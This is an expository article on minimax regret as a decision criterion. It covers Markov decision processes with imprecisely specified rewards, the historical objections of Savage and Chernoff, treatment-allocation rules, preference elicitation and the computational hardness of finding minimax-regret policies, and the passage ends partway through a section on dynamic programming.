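# Minimax regret for decision processes with imprecisely specified rewards

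## Planning when the reward function is only partly known

Minimax regret is a rule for making choices when someone can list the possibilities but has no probabilities for them. The regret of a choice is the gap between what it yields and what the best available choice would have yielded. The decision maker picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, and it has attracted objections ever since. In 2009 computer scientists began to apply it to agents that act over many steps when designers or users have given only partial information about the agent's reward function. This function assigns a number to how good each action is in each situation.

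### Policies as occupancy frequencies

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(t | s, a), the chance of landing in state t after taking action a in state s. These probabilities are the dynamics. An MDP also has a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, a distribution α over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of rewards with every step. A policy fixes which action to take in each state. A randomised policy gives probabilities over actions instead. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

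V = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

That sum runs through time. One can also sort the same rewards by where the agent earns them. Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step k counting only γ to the power k. These numbers are the policy's occupancy frequencies. Each visit earns r(s, a), so the value is the dot product of two vectors:

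V = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a) = r·f

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a policy takes action a once in the starting state s, moves to state t, and takes action b there forever. Then f(s, a) is 1, f(t, b) is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the value is r(s, a) + 9 r(t, b).

Not every vector of frequencies is achievable. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the standard conditions. The frequencies cannot be negative, and for each state t the total frequency must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow in from elsewhere:

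Σₐ f(t, a) = α(t) + γ Σ P(t | s, a) f(s, a), where the last sum runs over all s and a

Let F be the set of vectors that meet these conditions. Dividing f(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in s, so policies and frequency vectors are equivalent descriptions. When the reward function r is known, planning is the linear program of maximising r·f over F. F depends only on the dynamics, not on the rewards, and the value of any fixed policy is linear in r.

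### Why rewards are harder to specify than dynamics

An agent can estimate transition probabilities by observing state transitions, but it can rarely observe rewards directly. Rewards also differ between users, while the dynamics stay the same. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the observable reward of the reinforcement-learning literature a "convenient fiction". *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) also considers rewards the greater challenge, because in practice people specify them by hand.

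Regan and Boutilier trace the difficulty of specifying rewards partly to the need to turn people's preferences into the precise numbers an MDP requires. Decision analysts have long found that people struggle to quantify how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Someone may be certain that a robot breaking a vase is worse than a robot arriving late, but have no idea whether it is five times worse or fifty.

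A full specification also requires many numbers, one for every pair of state and action. A small problem that Regan and Boutilier built, which divides three units of computing resource between two servers, has 90 states and 10 actions, so it requires 900 numbers. Fewer are needed when rewards depend on a few features of the situation, each with an unknown weight. The number of independent unknown parameters is called the reward dimension, and it can be far smaller than the number of pairs.

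The last cause is a confusion between immediate reward and long-term value. If r(s, a) is 0 and r(t, b) is 1 under the policy above, action a gives no immediate reward, but a person asked how good it is may well rate it highly because it leads to t. An answer of 9 would be correct as a long-term value, but a planner that treated it as a reward would count the benefits of t twice. Regan and Boutilier's method handles imprecise rewards but does not resolve this confusion.

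Questioning people until every reward value is exact is often wasted effort. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) point out in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* that, for one-off decisions, a very partial description of someone's preferences frequently settles which option is best, or nearly best. The same holds in MDPs, where rough bounds on rewards, together with the dynamics, may be enough to show that some parts of the state space are not worth visiting.

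### The reward set

In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) define an imprecise-reward MDP (IRMDP) as an MDP with fully known dynamics and a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions in place of a single one. They assume that 𝓡 is a bounded region defined by linear inequalities, which suits the kinds of information people can supply.

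An expert may give upper and lower bounds on the rewards at the outset, which makes 𝓡 a box. Answers to questions then shrink it. If a user confirms that r(s, a) is at least 5, the planner can discard every reward function with r(s, a) below 5. If the user prefers the policy with frequencies f to the one with frequencies g, the planner can add the inequality r·f ≥ r·g, which is linear because values are linear in r. Observed behaviour also adds constraints. If the planner assumes that a person acts optimally and sees that person follow g, then r·g ≥ r·f must hold for every f in F. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Infinitely many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, as Brown and colleagues note, and the function that is zero everywhere always fits.

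### Maximin, minimax regret and expected value

Different policies do well under different members of 𝓡, and the agent must still pick one. Most earlier work on imprecise MDPs used the maximin criterion, which ranks policies by their worst-case value:

Maximin value = max over f in F of [ min over r in 𝓡 of r·f ]

Regan and Boutilier found this too conservative, and chose minimax regret, which they define in stages:

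Regret(f, r) = max over g in F of ( r·g − r·f )

Max regret(f) = max over r in 𝓡 of Regret(f, r)

Minimax regret = min over f in F of Max regret(f)

The first line compares a policy with the best policy for one particular reward function. The second finds the adversarial reward, which is the reward function r that maximizes the policy's loss relative to the best policy for r. An opponent who saw the agent's policy and wanted to make this loss as large as possible would pick this r. The third line chooses a policy that minimizes this maximum loss. Any policy that achieves the minimum is a minimax-regret policy.

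Under maximin, a reward function that gives every policy a very low value can dominate the choice, even though nothing the agent does would help much. Under minimax regret, a low value counts against a policy only if some other policy would have done better with the same rewards. The economist Charles Manski, who uses minimax regret to study public policy, notes in *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023) that the two criteria agree if the best achievable value is the same in every possible state of the world, because minimising the largest shortfall from that value is then the same as maximising the worst value.

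A Bayesian planner instead puts a prior probability distribution over 𝓡 and maximises expected value. Because value is linear in r, the expectation of r·f is the mean reward function times f. The planner therefore only has to solve an ordinary MDP with the mean reward function, and the spread of the prior around that mean does not affect which policy is optimal.

### Acting or staying still

The three criteria can lead to different policies even when there is only one decision. Suppose an agent can act, which returns x, or stay still, which returns 0. The agent knows only that x lies between −1 and 10. Let p be the probability that the agent acts, so its policy has value px.

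Under maximin the agent stays still. The worst case for any p is x = −1, where the value is −p, and p = 0 maximizes that value. The upper bound on x doesn't affect this choice, so the agent would stay still even if x might be 10,000.

The max regret occurs at one of the two ends of the interval. If x is 10, the agent should have acted, and its regret is 10(1 − p). If x is −1, it should have stayed still, and its regret is p. An agent that cannot randomize faces a max regret of 1 if it acts and 10 if it stays still, so it acts. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives the general rule for deterministic choices between two options, which is that the agent should act when the upper and lower bounds on the advantage of acting have a positive sum. Here the sum is 10 − 1 = 9.

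The agent can do slightly better by randomising. Raising p lowers the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 10(1 − p) = p gives p = 10/11, so the max regret is 10/11 instead of 1.

| Policy | Value if x = −1 | Value if x = 10 | Worst value | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Act | −1 | 10 | −1 | 1 |
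| Act with probability 10/11 | −0.91 | 9.09 | −0.91 | 0.91 |

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) derives the same formula for a planner who divides a population between a familiar treatment worth W and a new one worth between L and U. The planner should give the new treatment to a share (U − W)/(U − L) of the population, which is 10/11 with the numbers above. In the paper's school example, pupils complete 2.7 grades on average under the existing curriculum and anywhere from 0 to 4 under the new programme, so 32.5% of them should get the new one. The gain from mixing depends on how close the max regrets of the two outright choices are. If x could lie anywhere between −10 and 10, either outright choice would have a max regret of 10, and choosing by a fair coin would halve it.

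Suppose the Bayesian believes that only the two end values are possible and that x is −1 with probability q. The expected return from acting is 10(1 − q) − q, or 10 − 11q, so the Bayesian acts whenever q is below 10/11. The same fraction turns up again because, at q = 10/11, the expected regret is 10/11 whatever p the agent picks. A policy's largest regret cannot be smaller than its average regret, so no policy can have a max regret below 10/11.

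### The guarantee and its reach

Write δ for the minimax regret of a reward set. By definition, if f is a minimax-regret policy, then for every reward function r in 𝓡 and every other policy g,

r·g ≤ r·f + δ

No policy beats the chosen one by more than δ in expected value under any of the possible reward functions. When δ is 0, the planner knows the policy is optimal without knowing the exact rewards. If the agent in the example learned only that x is not negative, acting would have no regret, even though x could still be anything from 0 to 10.

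Boutilier and colleagues observe that max regret also caps the expected loss under any prior over the same set, whereas Bayesian methods typically don't cap the actual loss. Suppose q is 0.95 in the two-value version of the example. The Bayesian policy stays still and forgoes the full 10 one time in twenty, so its average regret is 0.5. The randomised policy's is 0.91, so the Bayesian policy does better on average if the prior is sound. Boutilier and colleagues doubt that sound priors are easy to obtain for a wide class of users, and consider bounds easier to obtain and maintain. They also report that clients of automated procurement systems complained about merely probabilistic assurances and wanted a limit on how much money they might be forgoing. Minimax regret provides such a limit, but can require a lot of computation for MDPs.

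The guarantee does not hold if the true reward function lies outside 𝓡. It is also relative, so a policy with a tiny δ may still do very badly under a reward function for which every policy does. Finally, it concerns expected value, which averages over the agent's own randomisation as well as over the dynamics. An agent that acts with probability 10/11 randomises only once, so if it stays and x is 10, it loses all 10. Manski's planner does get the average, because the planner has a large population to divide.

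The regret bound δ is also specific to one set of policies and does not generally carry over to another. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this point about learning the values of several stakeholders in order to combine them and reuse them as the available policies change. A small δ does not show that the planner has learned anybody's preferences, since δ is small whenever all the available policies give much the same result.

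### Regret in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, "regret" and "minimax regret" usually mean something different. In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that plays K episodes and may change its policy after each. Its regret is its total shortfall from the optimal policy over all K episodes, and they use "minimax regret" for the largest expected regret over all MDPs of a given size. Their learner knows the rewards and has to discover the dynamics, the reverse of an IRMDP.

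Over K episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, the worst-case regret of any learner grows at least in proportion to √(H³SAK). Zamir and colleagues give the first algorithm to match that rate without extra logarithmic factors, once K is large enough. Because √K grows more slowly than K, the algorithm's average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as K increases.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish a learner's regret, which is a total over training, from their own measure, which is the worst-case loss of one fixed policy in a single episode and is computed before the agent acts. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) also uses the word in this second sense, for sets of MDPs that may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards.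 The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses both senses in close succession, defining the policy that minimises maximum regret over a class of models and then immediately discussing the growth rate of regret for learners. In an IRMDP there is no such rate, because the agent does not see its rewards as it acts. Its max regret falls only when somebody supplies information that shrinks the reward set.

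## 1951 to 2006: the minimax regret criterion and the objections to it

### From Wald's maximin to Savage's regret

In the 1940s Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a general theory of how to act on data. For people who have no prior distribution he favoured the minimax rule, which picks the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. If a loss is a gain with its sign reversed, this is the maximin criterion. Savage criticised it in 1951. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, quotes him calling the rule "ultrapessimistic" and complaining that it can lead people to act as though they knew nothing, however many experiments they run.

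Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) calls maximin "utterly untenable for statistics" and illustrates the complaint with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing the ladder away and buying another loses 1 unit of utility whatever its condition. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective, so throwing it away has the better worst case. Suppose the owner can run a free test that gives the right answer 99 times in 100. If the ladder is defective, an owner who follows the test can expect 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09, which is slightly worse than −1. Under maximin the owner therefore ignores the test and throws the ladder away, and would do the same with any test that ever passes a defective ladder.

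Minimizing maximum regret instead favors following the test. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, because the owner pays 1 and misses a gain of 1. Using a defective one has a regret of 9. Following the test has an expected regret of 0.09 if the ladder is defective and 0.02 if it is sound, so its maximum is 0.09, compared with 2 for always throwing the ladder away.

Savage at first thought minimax regret was Wald's idea. Wald treated problems in which the two rules coincide as typical, so Savage read the regret version (he called regret "loss") into Wald's work. Wald, who was tentatively sympathetic to the idea, told him in conversation that it was Savage's own.

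Minimax regret is sometimes open to the charge of ultrapessimism too. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, gives an example in which the charge applies to minimax regret but not to maximin. Manski's lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, include a related result by the economist Jörg Stoye. If a treatment's effect may vary without restriction along a continuous characteristic such as exact blood pressure, a minimax-regret planner ignores the trial data. No two patients have exactly the same reading, so one patient's outcome puts no limit on the effect for another.

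Regan and Boutilier describe minimax regret as "originally suggested (though not endorsed)" by Savage, and his book supports this. In the early chapters, he uses axioms to derive a different rule, which is to maximise expected utility under one's own probabilities. He later proposes minimax regret, tentatively, as a compromise for a group whose members agree about how good each outcome is but disagree about probabilities. For each member, an act's loss is how far it falls short of that member's favourite act. The group chooses the act that minimises the largest loss to any member. Replacing the members with candidate reward functions gives the formula for minimax regret in an IRMDP.

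Savage had several objections to the group rule. He called it "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or a hundred. Members can also gain by lying about their beliefs, and they may want to back out later. In his example, Peter is sure that 55% of voters backed a proposal and Paul is sure that 55% opposed it. They must place a joint bet on which side won, after looking at a random sample of 1,001 ballots. The minimax plan is to bet on whichever side leads in the sample. This lowers the largest loss from 0.5 to about 0.0008, because each man is confident that the sample will favor the side he thinks won. But once they have seen the ballots, one of them will think that an unrepresentative sample has made them bet on the wrong side.

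### An option that nobody takes

Regret compares a policy with the best one available, so it depends on which other policies are available. Suppose the agent that could act or stay still has a third policy, D, and x can only be 10 or −1. D returns −20 if x is 10 and 12 if x is −1.

| Policy | Value if x = 10 | Value if x = −1 | Regret if x = 10 | Regret if x = −1 | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
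| Act | 10 | −1 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| D | −20 | 12 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Without D, acting had a max regret of 1 and staying still had a max regret of 10, so an agent that could not randomise chose to act. With D available, the agent stays still, even though it doesn't pick D and D doesn't change what the other two policies return. D raises the best achievable value at x = −1 from 0 to 12, which raises the regret there from 1 to 13 for acting and from 0 to 12 for staying still. This makes x = −1 the worst case for both policies, so the 10 that the agent forgoes by staying still when x is 10 no longer affects the comparison.

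Under the other two criteria, D does not affect the choice between acting and staying still. A maximin agent stays still either way, and a Bayesian's preference depends only on the probability that x = −1.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Chernoff argues, in a passage Manski reproduces, that an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the others. Economists call this principle independence of irrelevant alternatives and call a criterion that violates it menu-dependent. At about the same time, the mathematician John Milnor was comparing criteria by their axioms, beginning with *Games Against Nature* (1951), and had a related requirement called row adjunction.

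Eric Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance* restates both requirements as conditions on choices from shorter and longer lists. Part of Chernoff's requirement is that someone who drops an option when the list is lengthened must now favour one of the additions. The agent above violates this by dropping acting and favouring staying still, which was already on the list. In this version, row adjunction requires that if two options tie for best on a short list, either both or neither are among the best on a longer one. Minimax regret violates this too. If x could only be 10 or −10, acting and staying still would tie with a max regret of 10, but adding a policy that returns −20 when x is 10 and 12 when x is −10 would leave staying still as the only choice.

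An agent that can randomise responds to D differently. Its best mixture is to use D with probability 13/43 and act otherwise, never staying still. The expected regret is then 30 × 13/43 if x is 10 and 13 × 30/43 if x is −1, about 9.07 either way. D is not irrelevant here, because the agent sometimes uses it. But randomising does not remove menu dependence. Suppose D is replaced by a policy E that returns −20 if x is 10 and 0.5 if x is −1. The agent never uses E, yet it acts with probability 19/22, down from 20/22 when neither D nor E is available.

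In an MDP, the menu is the set F of all achievable occupancy frequencies. Giving a robot a new tool enlarges F, which may change what the robot does even if it never picks up the tool.

### Replies to Chernoff

Menu dependence is limited, because a new option changes the regrets of the existing options only if it beats all of them under at least one possibility. If D returned −5 at x = −1 instead of 12, the regrets of acting and staying still would be the same as before D was added.

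The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that an axiom of this kind is not by itself a sound basis for judging a criterion, because the context of the decision matters. Manski asks instead what harm the violation does. He points out that a minimax-regret choice, when it is unique, is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. He concludes that menu dependence is no reason to dismiss the criterion. Others, including the game theorist Ken Binmore, have agreed with Chernoff.

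In the example, the result of Manski's test depends on whether the agent can randomise. If it can, staying still is dominated once D is available, because the mixture of acting and D returns about 0.93 if x is 10 and 2.93 if x is −1. The minimax-regret agent then stops using the policy of staying still. If the agent cannot randomise, none of the three policies is dominated, so the test cannot determine whether switching from acting to staying still was a mistake. That depends on what regret is supposed to measure. Manski values it as a measure of how much worse the agent's decision is because it doesn't know x, and D does increase that potential loss at x = −1. Someone who only wants to rank acting against staying still has no reason to care about a return of 12 that neither provides.

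Economists have also derived minimax regret from axioms that allow for menu dependence. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, list work by Takashi Hayashi (2008) and Stoye (2011, 2012) among the axiomatic foundations for criteria used in statistics. They endorse Stoye's approach of working out what behaviour each criterion implies and choosing the one whose implications seem most sensible.

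Judged this way, minimax regret has an advantage over maximin because it satisfies the axiom of independence, which says that mixing every option with the same extra prospect should not change the choice. A maximin agent prefers a sure 4 to a bet that pays 10 if x is 10 and nothing otherwise. Suppose a coin toss now decides whether the agent gets what it chose (heads) or a second bet that pays 10 only if x is −1 (tails). Choosing the first bet then has an expected value of 5 whether x is 10 or −1, while choosing the sure 4 has an expected value of 2 if x is 10 and 7 if x is −1. The maximin agent switches to the first bet, even though tails brings the same prospect whichever option it chooses.

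A minimax-regret agent takes the bet both times. The maximum regrets are 4 for the bet and 6 for the sure amount, and the coin halves both. The prospect on tails is part of every option, including the best one, so it cancels when an option's value is subtracted from the best value. It cancels only because the best available value is recalculated for each menu, which is also why D could change the choice.

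Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the possible payoffs in different states of the world overlap, and that a similar condition applies to minimax regret. In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) lists eight properties that a rational criterion should have and notes that no common criterion has them all. An iterated version of minimax regret, intended as a repair, has all eight, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions.

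### Plans that look worse halfway through

Menu dependence causes further trouble when decisions come in sequence, because each step rules out some options. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, describe a student two days before an exam that may turn out hard or easy. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. To put numbers on their example, let playing be worth 5 on the first day and 4 on the second. If the exam is hard, studying on both days earns 12 and never studying loses 7.

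| Plan | Value if hard | Value if easy | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 12 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Play, then study | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Play both days | 2 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

She plays on the first day, intending to study on the second. By then she can no longer study on both days, so she compares the two plans that remain. Studying is better by 3 if the exam is hard, and playing is better by 4 if it is easy. The max regret is now 4 for studying and 3 for playing, so she plays again, although she has learned nothing new overnight. Like D, the option of studying on both days had reversed her preference between the other two plans while it was available.

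Her problem is a small IRMDP with known dynamics and two candidate reward functions. An agent that recomputes its minimax-regret policy partway through, considering only the options still available, may abandon its plan in the same way.

One remedy is to keep lost options in the comparison. The student's maximum regret on the second day is then 7 for studying and 10 for playing, so she sticks to her plan. Halpern and Leung prove that this always prevents reversals if no new information arrives. If information does arrive, keeping the lost options is still necessary, but the decision maker's beliefs must also meet a condition that is hard to check. Some decision theorists reject the remedy because they consider it irrational to let options that are gone influence a choice.

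Another remedy is for the student to predict her own behaviour. She would realise that she won't study tomorrow, drop that plan, and compare studying on both days with playing on both. Studying has the lower maximum regret, 9 against 10, so she would start studying today. In an earlier paper, *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), Halpern and Leung point out that she could compute regret relative to all the plans or only those she would actually carry out, and they find both defensible.

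Lim and Park study the case in which data arrive between planning and acting. A minimax-regret rule then commits the decision maker in advance to an action for each possible result. They show that a Bayesian who started from a particular prior, called the least favourable prior, and updated it on the data would choose the same actions. In the act-or-stay example, this prior gives x = −1 a probability of 10/11, which changes to 30/43 once option D is available. A new option is no evidence about x, so these figures can't be anybody's honest opinion of it. Lim and Park suggest asking whether it would be reasonable to act on the updated prior. If not, the decision maker may well want to abandon the rule when the results come in, as Peter or Paul would.

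They also propose criteria that avoid the problem. These require the decision maker to say how likely each possible result is, which may be easier than giving probabilities for the underlying states of the world. For example, a development economist may have a good idea of what studies of cash transfers tend to find without being able to put a prior on everything that determines the transfers' effects.

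### How many people to treat

The randomised solution to the act-or-stay example is a case of a general rule for choosing treatments. Suppose a planner knows only that a treatment's effect lies between L, which is negative, and U, which is positive, and treats each person with probability p. The regret is at most U(1 − p) if the effect is positive and at most −Lp if it is negative. As in the example, the best p makes these two limits equal:

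U(1 − p) = −Lp, which gives p = U/(U − L)

The max regret is then −LU/(U − L). With L = −1 and U = 10, both the probability and the max regret are 10/11, as before.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the version for two treatments with uncertain results. If A yields between L_A and U_A and B yields between L_B and U_B, the share of people who should get B is

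(U_B − L_A) / [ (U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B) ]

The numerator is B's largest possible advantage over A, and the other term in the denominator is A's largest possible advantage over B. If A is the status quo and always yields 0, this is U/(U − L) again. Suppose the survival rate is between 40% and 70% under A and between 30% and 90% under B. B could be better by up to 50 percentage points and A by up to 40, so 5/9 of the patients should get B. The planner gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment is certain to be at least as good as the other, as Manski also notes in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019).

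Minimax regret can recommend treating identical people differently. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) calls this "maybe controversial" and observes that the criterion can require randomisation over a wide range of estimates, well beyond cases where the evidence is almost evenly balanced. Manski argues that splitting the population balances the error of choosing A when B is better against the error of choosing B when A is better. The planner avoids giving everyone the worse treatment but can no longer give everyone the better one.

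*Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (Zhang, Luo and He, 2026) applies minimax regret without randomising to treatments that help some people and harm others. Even a perfect trial can only bound the share of people who benefit, because nobody is observed both with and without the treatment. The paper's rule is to treat if the midpoint of the bounds exceeds a threshold, which is one half if each person who benefits gains as much as each of the others loses. Suppose between 30% and 80% of a group would benefit. The midpoint is 55%, so with equal gains and losses the planner treats the whole group. If the loss were twice the gain, the threshold would be two thirds and the planner would treat nobody. With gains and losses of 1, the average effect lies between −0.4 and 0.6, so a minimax-regret planner who could randomise would treat 60% of the group.

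### Choosing questions about utilities

In these problems the uncertainty is about what will happen, but in 2006 Boutilier, Patrascu, Poupart and Schuurmans applied minimax regret to uncertainty about what a person wants. Their setting is a one-off choice among configurations of a product or system, with hard constraints on which features can be combined. The software that recommends a configuration has only bounds on the user's utilities. Listing every configuration would often be impractical, so they assume utility is a sum of terms that each depend on a few features, and find the minimax-regret configuration with mixed-integer programs (linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers).

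The same calculation helps determine what to ask the user next. Suppose a buyer must choose one of three cars, and the program has separate bounds on how much the buyer would value each.

| Car | Lowest utility | Highest utility | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 70 | 15 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 48 | 60 |

The program would recommend A, whose worst case is that A is worth 45 and B is worth 60. C's value is the most uncertain, but asking the buyer about it would not help. Even an exact answer would leave A's max regret at 15, because that figure comes from the comparison with B.

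A better question is whether A is worth at least 55. If the buyer says yes, the max regret of A falls to 60 − 55 = 5. If the buyer says no, A is worth at most 55, so the program can recommend B, with a max regret of 55 − 50 = 5. Either answer cuts the minimax regret from 15 to 5. A question about whether a parameter is at least a given number is called a bound query. The program can keep asking bound queries until the remaining regret is small enough for the buyer to accept, and it may never need to find out what C is worth.

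Regan and Boutilier, who extended this approach to MDPs three years later, cite the 2006 paper as evidence that minimax regret is very effective at guiding elicitation in one-shot problems. The objections in this section matter less in this kind of elicitation than they might elsewhere, because if the list of products stays the same while the program asks its questions, the comparison isn't affected by options being added or removed. Adding a car to the catalogue could still change which of the existing cars the program recommends.

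## 1994 to 2009: why a minimax-regret policy is hard to compute

Finding the minimax-regret choice among three cars takes a few subtractions. An MDP with 90 states and 10 actions has 10⁹⁰ deterministic policies, but when the reward function is known, linear programming finds the best one without listing them all. The problem is harder when the planner knows only a set of possible reward functions and has to find the one under which a policy falls furthest short of the best policy for that function.

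### Linear programs with interval objectives

Operations researchers worked on this problem before anyone posed it for MDPs. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, and the weights are often profits or prices that nobody knows exactly. *Minimax regret in linear programming problems with an interval objective function* (Inuiguchi and Kume, 1994) and *Minimax regret solution to linear programming problems with an interval objective function* (Inuiguchi and Sakawa, 1995) applied minimax regret to programs in which each weight is known only to lie in an interval. An IRMDP with interval rewards is such a program, with the rewards as its weights.

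Inuiguchi and Sakawa compare each candidate with the solutions that are optimal for at least one choice of weights. Their relaxation procedure solves the problem with some constraints left out, adds constraints that the answer violates, and repeats. Each round uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs.

Laguna and Mausser (1998) describe an algorithm that alternates between a linear program, which produces a candidate solution, and a mixed-integer program, which computes that solution's max regret. They found a better formulation of the mixed-integer program, but solving it exactly still took a lot of computation. *A heuristic to minimax absolute regret for linear programs* presents an approximate method instead.

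Averbakh and Lebedev (2005), in *On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming*, proved that the interval problem is strongly NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems in scheduling, routing and logic, none of which has a known fast algorithm. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small. The problem can be solved fast if the planner instead has an explicit list of possible weight vectors. This was the first known example of a minimax-regret problem that is hard for intervals but easy for lists.

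MDPs are a special kind of linear program, and a special case can be easier than the general one, so the hardness of computing a minimax-regret policy for MDPs needed a separate proof.

### Xu and Mannor's proof

In *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that computing minimax regret is NP-hard for MDPs with known dynamics and uncertain rewards. They call a policy's regret "parametric regret" to distinguish it from a learner's regret. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2009), gives the full argument for reward sets defined by linear inequalities.

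Xu first shows that the agent does not need to remember its past. For any policy that depends on the history, some policy that depends only on the current state has the same occupancy frequencies. The two policies therefore have the same value under every reward function, and so the same max regret.

The hardness proof starts from the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether some linear inequalities in n unknowns can all hold with every unknown equal to 0 or 1. Xu turns any instance of this problem into an MDP. The agent first either accepts a fixed loss of 1 or goes on to n further states. In state i it has two actions, with rewards −xᵢ and −(1 − xᵢ), where xᵢ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The reward set contains every choice of x₁, …, xₙ that satisfies the inequalities.

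The policy that accepts the loss of 1 can have a regret of 1 only if some other policy loses nothing, because no reward is positive. In state i the better action loses the smaller of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ, so the agent loses nothing there only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. The first policy's max regret is therefore 1 if the puzzle has a solution and less than 1 otherwise, so anyone who could compute that max regret fast could also solve the puzzle fast.

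The theorem concerns computing the max regret of a single given policy. Xu infers that finding the policy with the smallest max regret is intractable too. The proof requires the two rewards in each state to add up to −1 and uses inequalities that link rewards in different states. It does not cover reward sets where each reward varies independently within its own interval.

### Maximising a convex function

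Xu's construction depends on a property that all IRMDPs share. Write V*(r) for the value of the best policy under the reward function r:

V*(r) = max over g in F of r·g

Max regret(f) = max over r in 𝓡 of [ V*(r) − r·f ]

Each policy's value is linear in r, and V* is the maximum of these linear functions at every point, so it is convex. Its value halfway between two reward functions is at most the average of its values at the two, because a single policy has to serve for the halfway point, while each end can have its own best policy. Subtracting the linear term r·f preserves convexity, so the adversary has to maximise a convex function over the reward set.

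In the act-or-stay example, where x lies between −1 and 10, an agent that acts with probability 1/2 has a regret of x/2 when x is positive and −x/2 when x is negative. The graph of regret against x is a V with its lowest point at x = 0. A search that starts at x = −0.5 and only moves uphill stops at x = −1, where the regret is 0.5, and misses the maximum of 5 at x = 10.

With one unknown reward, the adversary only has to check both ends of its range. More generally, a convex function over a bounded region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a vertex, or corner. A box with n unknown rewards has 2ⁿ vertices, which is about 10²⁷¹ for the 900 rewards of the 90-state problem, and Regan and Boutilier rule out listing them. A linear function over the same box also reaches its maximum at a vertex, but moving uphill from any starting point will find it. A convex function can have many local maxima,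 so the same method can stop at one that isn't the highest.

The planner's side of the problem is easier. For a fixed reward function, regret is linear in f, so max regret is convex in f, and any local minimum the planner finds is a global minimum. Xu uses this in an algorithm that finds the adversarial reward for the current policy, moves the occupancy frequencies a little in the direction of that reward, returns to the nearest point of F, and repeats with smaller steps. The algorithm eventually gets close to the minimum, but every round requires solving the adversary's NP-hard problem, for which Xu uses a mixed-integer program.

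Maximin avoids this difficulty because its adversary minimises r·f, which is linear in r. With independent intervals, the worst reward function puts every reward at its lower bound, whatever the policy, because occupancy frequencies are never negative. The planner therefore solves one ordinary MDP with those rewards. Under minimax regret, the worst reward function combines low rewards where the agent goes with high rewards where some rival policy would have gone, so it depends on both policies.

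The survey by Aissi, Bazgan and Vanderpooten, *Min-max and min-max regret versions of combinatorial optimization problems*, illustrates the difference between maximin and minimax regret with six possible investments, a budget of 12 and an interval for each profit. Maximin selects investments 1, 3 and 5, which guarantee a profit of 8, and this choice does not depend on the upper bounds. Minimax regret selects 1, 5 and 6, with a maximum regret of 7. If the upper bound for investment 3 rises from 5 to 8, the maximin choice stays the same, but the minimax-regret choice changes to 3, 5 and 6.

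### Why working backwards fails

The usual way to solve an MDP is dynamic programming, which finds the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on back to the start. It also works for maximin, but Regan and Boutilier decided against it for minimax regret because it would let the adversary set the rewards separately at each step.

Suppose an agent that cannot randomise decides twice whether to act. Acting returns x each time, where x is the same unknown number between −10 and 10. Acting twice or not at all has a maximum regret of 20. Acting exactly once minimises maximum regret, at 10, because the agent misses one gain of 10 if x is 10 and suffers one loss of 10 if x is −10.

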